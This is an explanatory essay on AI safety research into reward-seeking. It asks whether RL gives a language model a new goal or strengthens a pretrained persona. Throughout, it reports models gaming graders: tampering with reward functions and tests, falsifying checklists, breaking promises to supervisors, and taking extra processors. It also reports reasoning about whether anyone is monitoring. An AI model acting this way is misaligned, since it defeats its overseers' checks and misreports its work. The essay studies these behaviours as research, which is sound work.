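# Does Generalized Reward-Seeking Show That Training Created a New Goal in a Language Model?

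## What is reward-seeking, and why does it raise a question about characters?

Reward-seeking is the tendency of a trained AI model to fit its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a small example. The researchers used a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) from late in a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They asked the checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained an apparently stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model concluded in its written reasoning that it should give an even number, and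 it answered 4.

Inability can't explain that answer, since the task is trivial and the request was clear. The researchers picked the transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. In the same team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), an early and a late checkpoint from the run both aimed their final action at the grader in roughly 40% of transcripts, on tests built to bring this out. The example is therefore not an isolated case, but it doesn't show that the later training caused the behaviour. Across five tests that gave the model information about a grader or a choice between authorities, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth. The team's evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a different method, which changes the model's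 beliefs through further training instead of changing the prompt.

If the model that answered 4 wants reward, it is unclear what exactly has that want, because language models begin as predictors of text written by and about many people.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, pretraining, the network receives text from books, news articles, code and web forums. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the sum, over all the text, of −log P(next token | everything before it).

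Predicting text well takes some grasp of arithmetic and of people, though neither appears in that formula. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a network needs a procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly. They also describe a short story that a pretrained Claude model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model can simulate in this way a persona. One network can simulate a huge number of personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs.

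A pretrained model can already work as a crude assistant. A developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and someone labelled "Assistant", and the model predicts the Assistant's reply. Post-training then adjusts the model so that these replies come closer to what the developer prefers. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader scores each attempt. For a coding task the grader may be a suite of automatic tests, and for conversation it may be a second model trained to imitate human judgements. An algorithm then makes higher-scoring outputs more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning that preceded a good score also becomes more probable.

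The score depends on the output, so models that produce the same output for different reasons can earn the same score. If one model writes correct code because the user needs it, and another writes the same code because it expects tests, RL reinforces both equally. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The problem did not show in its training scores. It is even harder to distinguish a model that tracks its grader from one that does what its designers meant, because the two act alike wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

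### Hacking, seeking, tampering and metagaming

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They compare a proxy reward, which the system optimises, with the true reward, which stands for what the designers care about. Hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The definition covers only the relationship between the two reward functions, not what goes on inside the system.

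Reward-seeking is a claim about what happens inside a model. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor watching a deployed system. "Belief" can be understood in a modest sense here, since in practice the researchers check whether behaviour changes when they change the information about the grader that the model has absorbed. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree on a given kind of input, so the same model might attend to graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in ordinary chat.

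Each of the two can occur alone:

- *Hacking without seeking.* An RL agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, and never finished the race. That is a reward hack. But the agent had no notion of a grader, and a habit of steering towards points accounts for everything it did.
- *Seeking without hacking.* In one coding test, a model can finish the job only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the late o3 checkpoint on invented documents about what the grader rewards. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, the model broke its promise in 87% of runs. When they described one that rewards honesty, the figure was 9%. The copy that mostly kept its word exploited nothing and, judged on its actions, behaved well. Its honesty still depended to a large extent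 on what it took the grader to want.

The definition of reward-seeking also leaves out motive. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because they look the same under oversight. Showing that a model seeks reward therefore doesn't show that reward is its ultimate aim.

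Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent may interfere with the reward function itself, meaning either the program that computes the score or the human feedback that trains that program, or with the information that the function receives about the world. In one hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to learn from its user whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can collect more reward by altering its reward function and avoiding correction. The CoastRunners boat did not tamper with its reward, because its scoring rule worked as written, and the paper explicitly excludes that sort of gaming from tampering.

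The last term, metagaming, comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move inside it. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the word to a model that reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. In one transcript, the instructions forbid the model to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considers whether anyone could tell if it did, decides that someone may be monitoring, and concludes that it had better comply.

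Metagaming is a kind of reasoning, whereas reward-seeking means that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model may speculate at length about who is watching and still do what the user asked, or go against what it thinks the grader prefers. It may also seek reward without metagaming if the scenario openly supplies the grader's preferences. The odd-number case is close to this. The metadata looked out of place in the conversation, but it included the grader's preference, so the model had little to guess.

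### Where would a pursuit of reward come from?

According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely explain how the finished system behaves. Marks and colleagues, who named and set out this account but do not claim to have invented it, support it with evidence from how language models generalise and from the internal representations they reuse after pretraining.

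The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining leaves the network with a spread of hypotheses about this character, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on a reply y to a prompt x strengthens the hypotheses that predicted y and weakens those that predicted something else. Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule:

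P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Some invented numbers show how fast this could work. Suppose the network initially gives a 1% chance that the Assistant is a character who games tests. Such a character would exploit a faulty test half the time, while any other character would do so 1% of the time. After one rewarded exploit, the probability of a test-gamer is about a third, and after two it is about 96%. Real training does not run this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the literal reading is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a character with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so if post-training were nothing but selection, every aim of the finished assistant would have to belong to some character the network could already simulate.

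So if post-training only selects and refines characters, where does a general pursuit of reward come from?

Pretraining text contains many reward-seeking characters, such as students who revise only what will be on the exam and employees who focus on the metrics they are judged by. It also includes textbooks and stories in which AI systems maximise reward. One reader commenting on the forum version of the o3 study, *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggested that pretraining already supplies concepts such as tests, evaluators and success criteria, and that RL strengthens whichever of them help to produce higher-scoring output. That seems plausible but incomplete, because having the concept of a grader is different from caring about its approval. A network that can write an exam-obsessed student can also write a teacher who despises cramming, and both characters know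 what a grader is.

The rival answer is that RL can create a goal by itself. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random numbers have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, without human games to learn from. Those networks had no characters to draw on, so whatever pursuit of winning they acquired came from training alone. It is much less clear whether the same thing happens in a network that starts with many ready-made characters, since adapting one of them may be easier than building something new. Marks and colleagues leave this question open. They don't claim that the persona selection model explains everything an assistant does, and they accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as a company's own format for calling software tools. Their impression is that the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but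 they find it plausible that it will.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that explicit reasoning about reward and oversight increased over a stretch of the o3 run. They also looked for a misaligned persona of the kind other researchers had found in models trained on narrow bad behaviour, and found none. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over the same stretch. These findings count against the idea that rewarded cheating had brought out a misaligned persona, since there was little cheating to reward and no sign of such a persona. They count much less against a milder character, such as a conscientious exam candidate who badly wants to pass, because such a character could think about the examiner constantly without seeming malicious.

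The model could also answer 4 without pursuing reward in general. A habit of complying with anything labelled "grader" would be enough, as would a learned sense that prompts with scoring metadata call for a different sort of reply.

Which of these answers is right matters in practice. If the Assistant's character accounts for everything the system does, developers can make the system safe by giving that character safe intentions, and they can study the character much as they would study a person. If RL has added an aim that belongs to no character, developers could understand the Assistant completely and still be unable to explain some of the system's behaviour, perhaps the most important part.

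The two sides may also be closer than they look. In the comments under *The Persona Selection Model*, one participant describes a future in which heavy RL gradually distorts an assistant's original identity until it is unrecognisable. When asked whose goals the resulting system would have, the participant says the Assistant's, but adds that the distinction between the Assistant and the network is by then breaking down. The participant compares this to mammalian forelimbs, which descend from one ancestral structure but have become very different from it and from each other. Something descended from the Assistant might likewise survive without resembling any persona in the pretraining text. The goal of getting reward could then have developed from something learned in pretraining, even if no pretrained character had that goal.

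## What would count as a goal that no pretrained character had?

If heavy training turned the Assistant into something that resembles no character in the training text, whether its pursuit of reward was a new goal would depend on what counts as a goal and what counts as new. Psychologists, working mostly with rats, have tested for goals for decades.

### Telling a goal from a habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food or out of habit, and watching it press can't show which. The standard test, as Bouton explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), is to make the rat dislike the food. Experimenters give the rat pellets away from the lever and make it ill with an injection. They then return it to the lever and record how often it presses when no pellets arrive. Illness never followed a press, but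 a rat that was pressing to get pellets now presses less, while a rat that was pressing out of habit continues even though it would refuse to eat the pellets.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a survey of this research, gives two conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour has to reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal has to want that result at the moment of choice. Researchers who change what a language model believes about its grader test the first condition. An equivalent of the injection would have to make reward itself worthless to the model without changing its beliefs, and it is much less obvious what could do that. So an experiment on beliefs can show that a model uses information about its grader without showing what the model ultimately wants.

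The amount of training is a poor guide to whether a behaviour will be habitual or goal-directed. In one experiment from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was sounding. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the experimenters had spoiled the food, which suggests that the pressing had not become a habit. Other set-ups can produce a habit in about 360 rewarded presses. The difference was how predictable the food was, since rats formed a habit when they earned a pellet during every tone but not when they earned one during only half of the tones. We can't assume that the same holds for neural networks, but the result undercuts the idea that a behaviour must be automatic because RL has rewarded it many times.

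Philosophers make a similar distinction between tending to cause something and wanting it. The simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) equates wanting something with being disposed to act so as to bring it about, which implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. The usual fix is to say that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The woman doesn't have that disposition, because she would not take up humming if she learned that it caused stuttering.

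The repaired version still has a counterexample that matters for language models. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. A model that has read hundreds of documents about a grader who rewards flattery might likewise flatter because so much text about flattery has made flattery more probable. An experimenter can check for this with documents that describe the same behaviour but say that someone other than the grader prefers it.

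A goal should also show up in more than one way of acting. A thermostat that appears to aim at 68 degrees has a switch that closes at 66 and opens at 70, and Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that this one mechanism accounts for everything it does. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he contrasts this with an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but in each case the animal thinks that what it is doing will get it food. Comparable evidence in a model would be its turning to quite different means when its designers close off a familiar route to a high score.

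We would also expect a goal to persist when the surroundings change. Bouton reports that habits depend more on their context than goal-directed actions do, so behaviour that vanishes when the task looks different is more likely to be a habit. It could still come from a goal, though, because a desire can be inactive for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them and hardly thinks about them for most of that time.

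A failure to respond is also ambiguous. In several earlier studies, people learned to press keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Many kept pressing for it, and the researchers concluded that they had formed habits after as little as a day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the students money. Habit-like pressing was much rarer. It was most common among students for whom the devaluation had worked badly, including those who had misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, if researchers tell a model that its grader has changed and it behaves as before, they need to check that it registered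 the change before they call its behaviour a habit.

A single model can show both a goal and a habit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. By any reasonable standard the model was trying to reach the end of the maze, but it also seems to have had a habit of going after keys. A few fixed habits therefore don't show that a model lacks a general goal.

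Arghal and colleagues also point out that a model may fail to reach a goal only because it lacks the ability. They therefore examined the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, using probes, which are small programs trained to read information from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the positions of the model and the goal.

### A pattern in behaviour or a state inside the network

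Recent philosophical work is fairly willing to attribute beliefs and desires to AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire, from undemanding to demanding, and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have both. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved. It adds that if treating a system as an agent helps explain what it does, that is good evidence that it is one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. A model can have one without the other, and theories of desire then disagree about whether it has desires.

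Daniel Dennett thinks that whether a system has a goal depends on the pattern in its behaviour. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that if such predictions succeed reliably and over a wide range, the system really has those beliefs and desires. Thermostats barely qualify, and lecterns don't, because anyone can predict that a lectern will stay put without describing it as wanting to. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

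A functionalist holds instead that a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles typical of desire, such as combining with beliefs to produce action and directing attention to information about the thing desired. A model whose reasoning keeps returning to its grader shows something like the second role. Other typical roles, such as causing pleasure when one gets what one wants, have no clear application to a language model, and what counts as "enough" is vague even for people.

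Suppose that RL has left a model with several thousand separate rules, such as one for satisfying test suites and another for judges who like long answers, but with no state that represents reward in general. "It wants high scores" might still be the best short description of what the model does. Dennett would then say that it does want high scores, while a functionalist who could read the network would deny it. The two views could also disagree in the opposite direction. A network might contain a single state that represents reward and pushes the model towards it, while other states outweigh it in nearly every situation. The functionalist would call this a weak desire, but somebody could predict the model's behaviour just as well without assuming that desire.

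Dennett insists that a pattern in behaviour doesn't guarantee a matching pattern in the brain, but he gives a reason to expect the two together. When engineers expand the range of situations a system must handle by even a tenth, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, so anything that copes as widely as a person does must rely on compact, general principles. If he is right, a long list of rules will fail on tasks unlike those in training, while a compact aim might not. Behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is therefore good evidence about a model's goals under either theory.

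Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are sceptical of both approaches. They conclude that nobody can measure goals objectively, because any measure only shows how well some formal model fits the system. This seems less damaging than it sounds, since the question about reward-seeking only requires comparing how well rival descriptions fit. Their worry about granularity is harder to dismiss. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Likewise, the o3 checkpoint's answer of 4 is consistent with aiming to satisfy that grader, graders in general, or whoever seemed to be in charge.

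### Three senses of "new"

A goal has new content if no character in the pretraining text wants that thing, and whether one does depends largely on how specifically the goal is described. Reward-seeking, described broadly, clearly isn't new, because the text includes students who cram for exams, employees who chase targets and fictional characters who maximise reward. Researchers have also written about AI systems that game their scores, so if a model was pretrained on recent web text, its training data very likely included accounts of the CoastRunners boat and of language models that exploited their tests.

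Models do draw on such material. Researchers wrote the start of a Claude Opus 4 reply, consisting of private reasoning about the need to hide a secret goal, and had the model generate the rest. The goal it generated was making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal, and conclude that the network selected a secret goal that would suit an AI character. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining text made the assistant behave worse after post-training, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Later models also train on accounts of earlier assistants, so a goal that was new in one generation may already appear in the training text of the next.

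Most human characters who chase scores want them as a means to something else, such as a university place or a bonus. Characters who want the score for its own sake are much rarer among people, but the pretraining text has a precedent for that goal too, in the textbook reward-maximiser.

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 research, gives a reason for doubt in a comment under the forum post *RL creates split personas*. The team had deliberately trained models to care about one particular authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and its paper described these models as personas. Schoen now thinks the word is less than ideal, because there isn't a "type of guy" who optimises for the approval of OpenAI's leadership.

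If the claim that no pretrained character had a goal is about the goal's content, it depends on describing the goal in very fine detail. Courtiers and yes-men are stock characters, and a network that can write a courtier can presumably write one who serves a named board of directors. Dennett points out that language lets people form absurdly specific desires, such as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. People can imagine a character who wants exactly that meal without ever having met one.

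But Schoen's remark also exposes a weakness in the persona hypothesis. If any combination of familiar elements counts as a pretrained character, then no goal that can be put into words could have new content, so no goal's content could refute the hypothesis. To be definite, the hypothesis must include the claim that reward-seeking belongs to a recognisable kind of person and brings that person's other traits with it, which researchers can check.

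A familiar goal can also count as new if it now outranks the others. Another commenter on *RL creates split personas* compares the effect of RL to addiction, saying that the training installs behaviours that often override the rest of the persona, and that the model finds unrelated reasons to justify them. The usual measure of a desire's strength is what the agent does when it can't satisfy two desires at once, so a test of a goal's priority needs a conflict, such as one between finishing a job and keeping a promise to a supervisor. But the rates at which a model favours one goal over another are hard to compare across settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man may be more ready to help a child when he is wide awake and in a good mood, without caring about the child any less when he is tired.

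An aim may change from a means into an end while its content stays the same. According to one theory in the encyclopedia, an infant at first wants its mother nearby because she brings food and dry clothes. After repeatedly associating her with those comforts, the infant comes to want her presence for its own sake.

The third possibility is that machinery outside any character pursues the goal. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of that machinery. In one, the network is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. In the other, the network is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. There are also possibilities in between, such as machinery that only chooses which character appears.

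It is hard to establish by experiment whether a goal belongs to the network or to the Assistant character. In one test, the prompt broke off while a user was tossing a coin. Heads meant that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a task it likes, and tails meant one it strongly dislikes. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained network underneath gave roughly even odds. Preferences therefore influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is correct.

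The new-goal hypothesis requires either new content or a new seat. New standing alone is compatible with the persona hypothesis, because refining a character can include changing what the character cares about most. There must be some limit to this. If knowing what the grader rewards helps predict what the model does, and knowing the character no longer does, then attributing the aim to the character explains little.

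### Four hypotheses and their predictions

Four explanations of generalised reward-seeking are worth comparing:

- *Habits.* The model learned a set of tricks and a readiness to use them, with no general aim.
- *New goal.* Training gave the model an aim at reward that no pretrained character supplied.
- *Persona.* Training strengthened a character, built from pretrained material, who games tests.
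- *Context-switching.* Training taught the model which character or belief pays in which setting, though no single character wants reward.

The context-switching hypothesis, from the post *RL creates split personas*, is that rewarding a hack teaches a model both that hacking is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like this one. Training in other environments weakens or cancels the general lesson, but part of the conditional one survives. The model can then behave very well in conversation and badly in complicated coding tasks. It may learn beliefs as well as traits for a particular setting, such as the belief that the setting is only a simulation.

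Each of these explanations can accommodate almost any single transcript, so the fact that a result fits one of them is worth little. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier on that hypothesis than on its rival. For hypotheses A and B and an observation E, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

If E is 90% likely under both hypotheses, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking E is. If E is 80% likely under A and 40% likely under B, the odds on A double. Four independent results of that kind would multiply the odds by sixteen, but four transcripts that reflect the same quirk of one model provide little more evidence than one.

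The likelihoods also have to come from what each hypothesis predicted beforehand, which is hard to determine when the hypotheses are this loose. Schoen is unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted differently, in advance, about the models already observed trying to please graders. The table gives a reasonable reading of what each hypothesis predicts.

| What researchers observe | Habits | New goal | Persona | Context-switching |
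|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | Weak, and mostly where a learned trick still applies | Broad, including means that the model never practised | Broad, wherever such a character would game the task | Patchy, following resemblance to training settings |
| Response to changed beliefs about the grader | Little or none | Strong, even when the grader's wishes are bizarre | Strong, but within what the character would be willing to do | Strong only if the new belief cues a different character |
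| Accompanying traits | None beyond the tricks | None needed, apart from those that help to get reward | Those that go with test-gaming in pretraining text | Different traits in different settings |
| Behaviour where no grader is in view | Tricks continue if the task looks familiar | A search for hidden graders, or no particular direction | The character's other traits remain, with less effort spent on scores | Whatever character the setting calls up, often the ordinary Assistant |
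| Internal representations | No shared representation of reward that drives behaviour | A shared one that drives choices whichever character is speaking | Representations of such characters that existed before post-training | Representations of the setting, which activate different characters |

Broad transfer of reward-seeking would be evidence against habits and, to a lesser extent, against context-switching, but it would hardly help distinguish a new goal from a persona. The same is true of behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader. A simple set of tricks does not explain well why copies of the o3 checkpoint kept or broke their promise depending on what they had read, but an ambitious exam candidate and a pure reward-maximiser might both behave that way. Tests using graders with pointless or degrading preferences would distinguish the two better, because most candidates would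 at some point refuse to go along.

Context-switching is harder to place in that row. *RL creates split personas* describes a hypothetical model trained to reply with a single token whenever a prompt contains the word "banana". It suggests that the model would probably not picture a grader who enjoys such replies, and would just have learned what to do on seeing the word. By the same logic, a document about a grader could cue a certain way of behaving without the model working out what would earn a reward.

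The persona hypothesis is most open to refutation in its predictions about accompanying traits, but only if its supporters name the character in advance. Suppose they think four kinds of test-gamer are equally likely and only one is malicious. They should then expect to find no malice 75% of the time. Even if a new goal never brought malice with it, finding none would raise the odds in favor of a new goal by only a third. With numbers like these, OpenAI's failure to find a misaligned persona in the o3 run is weak evidence against personas in general, though it is strong evidence against the malicious one if the search was thorough.

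Behaviour with no grader in view may be the hardest test to interpret, although it sounds like the most revealing. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that wants cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so a mouse seeking cheese looks the same as one wandering about. Similarly, a model that wanted only reward, and was sure that nobody was scoring it, would have no reason to prefer one action to another, and might fall back on its ordinary manner as the Assistant. A reward-seeking model might instead suspect a hidden grader and behave as if there were one. Researchers would need to know whether the model believed it was being scored before they could learn anything from its behaviour.

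Inspecting the network could help with that. Marks and colleagues report that networks reuse most of their pretrained representations after post-training, and that in one study fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. On its own, this is weaker evidence for the persona hypothesis than it seems, because a new goal would also need concepts of tests, scores and approval, and the easiest way to get them would be to reuse the ones from pretraining. The hypothesis would gain more support if the representation that drives reward-seeking also became active on pretraining text about people who cheat or cram, but not on text that merely mentions exams. Researchers may also miss new representations, because those a network builds from scratch during RL may be harder to interpret than those left over from pretraining.

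## How far does learned reward hacking carry over to new tasks?

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery, and the models occasionally went as far as reward tampering. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) builds on that experiment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study, models that had learned to cheat on low-stakes tasks also cheated in new ways elsewhere and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated settings.

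A model's edit to its own reward function shows that it wants reward only if it made the edit for the sake of the reward, and the reasoning that models wrote out in these experiments is mixed on this point. McKee-Reid and colleagues reran the series of tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In one transcript, the model planned to change the reward function so that its overseers would give it a higher score, which is a clear case of that motive. But the researchers also report that the reasoning is often less coherently deceptive. Some of the tasks involve a checklist of work that the model hasn't finished, and in some runs the model tried to do the remaining work, although its instructions said that it was too late. A model that alters a checklist as part of that effort is trying to help but doing it badly.

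Tampering was also hard to reproduce. With the standard method, in which the model makes single attempts and trains on those that score well, none of the three runs produced tampering, and two stopped early because the cheating wasn't spreading to the next task. When the model could see its score, reflect and try again within one conversation before training, two of the three runs produced a few cases of tampering. These experiments were small, so they provide little evidence about what a company's full training run would do.

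McKee-Reid and colleagues found that some cheating needs no training. On a task where the model could falsify its checklist, GPT-4o-mini never did so in 10,000 single attempts. It did so in 2% of runs where it could reflect and retry, and stronger models did so in up to 97%.

Cheating can carry over to a new task even without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, put AI agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions, and some agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When those agents later got a new problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. They had received no reward in between. Presumably they had picked up that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which is a belief about the situation rather than a goal. So carry-over alone doesn't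 show that a model has a trained goal. To find out what lasting effect training had, researchers have to test the model on new tasks where nothing it sees suggests cheating.

### Practising one cheat and using another

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of that test in *Countdown-Code*. Their models played an arithmetic game in which they had to write an expression that used each given number once and equaled a target. The models could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that tested the answer. Apart from a small formatting component, the reward depended only on whether the test passed. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and counted a run as reward hacking if the test passed but the arithmetic was wrong.

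Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat. The rest got better at arithmetic. The researchers then had models first imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. This had a large effect on the later RL. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from almost no cheating at the start of RL to cheating in over 96% of its final test runs. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, still never learned to cheat.

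Within the game, the cheating looks very much like habit, because each model relied almost entirely on one method even though both methods were available to it. Qwen2.5-7B tampered with the test in almost every case. A smaller Qwen model, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the problem in every case and never touched the test.

But the cheating changed form when the task changed. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, the models cheated by fitting their code to the visible tests, which the game had not rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the solutions that passed these tests did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it, and for the coding-specialised version it rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after imitating the o4-mini solutions and reached 17% after RL. Khalifa and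 colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a specific technique.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports something similar for a Qwen3-8B model trained on a hackable version of the same game. On a set of coding puzzles, the trained model's hacking rate was about 40%, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and it used a kind of cheat that had never appeared in training. On HumanEval, where it could reuse a cheat it had practised, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 8.7%. Both rates varied a lot between the eight training runs. The training method steers what the model learns about cheating into a removable add-on, and removing it brought the rates down to 9.9% and 1.2%. The cheating on unfamiliar tasks therefore depended on the same component as the cheating in the game, which would be surprising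 if the model had learned a few unrelated tricks.

"Disposition" seems like a fair word for this, but it is weaker than "goal". Fitting code to visible tests is probably the most obvious way to cheat at a programming exercise. The original models already did it occasionally and had presumably read about it many times. Training may just have made them more likely to use a trick they knew, and the habits hypothesis already allows for that. The increase can be large. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from hacking 28% of the time on separate tasks to 78% after training on examples of low-harm hacking. A more demanding test is whether a model will look for a way to cheat when none is obvious.

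### Training on many kinds of cheating

Yudelson and Ivanov tested this more broadly in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They used RL to train two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a large and varied set of coding tasks with exploitable scoring. They wanted to know what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, particularly in light of the worry that intense RL will give a capable model goals that are both strong and wrong.

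Earlier experiments mostly offered one to three cheats that worked every time, so a model could memorise them without reading the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov built tasks whose flaws depended on the problem, because they suspected a model that had to reason its way to each cheat would generalise further than one that repeated a formula. They also left out synthetic document finetuning, which several earlier experiments had used to teach models about the hacks beforehand, so their two models had to discover the hacks during RL, with some help from the order of the tasks.

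Both models learned to cheat reliably. The two researchers had tried to design one group of tasks so that no single cheat would work on all of them. Both models found one that did, but it never became their main method.

After reasoning about how to solve the problem, GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" and then worked through possible ways of cheating at length. Sometimes it had tried an honest solution first and failed. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, even when its cheats took several steps. "Let's cheat" may be a statement of intent, but it could also be a habit that RL reinforced, and Kimi cheated without writing anything like it.

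Both trained models attempted hacks much more often than the original models, and succeeded more often, on several sets of tasks that neither had trained on. These included a chess match against a strong program, coding problems that can't be passed honestly, and the tasks from the 2025 study of low-stakes cheating. In another task, a model had to speed up a calculation and could try to get more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more and more as training on the other tasks went on, mostly in ways that Yudelson and Ivanov hadn't anticipated. That result is hard to explain if the model had learned only a fixed list of tricks.

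On other tasks the models did surprisingly badly. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system, found the reward function and noticed that it was gameable. It usually didn't try very hard, but the few times it did look, it gamed the function successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models likewise took the best-rewarded action once they had found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Another task closely resembled part of the training, and Yudelson and Ivanov expected the models to cheat on it every time, but it was too hard for them.

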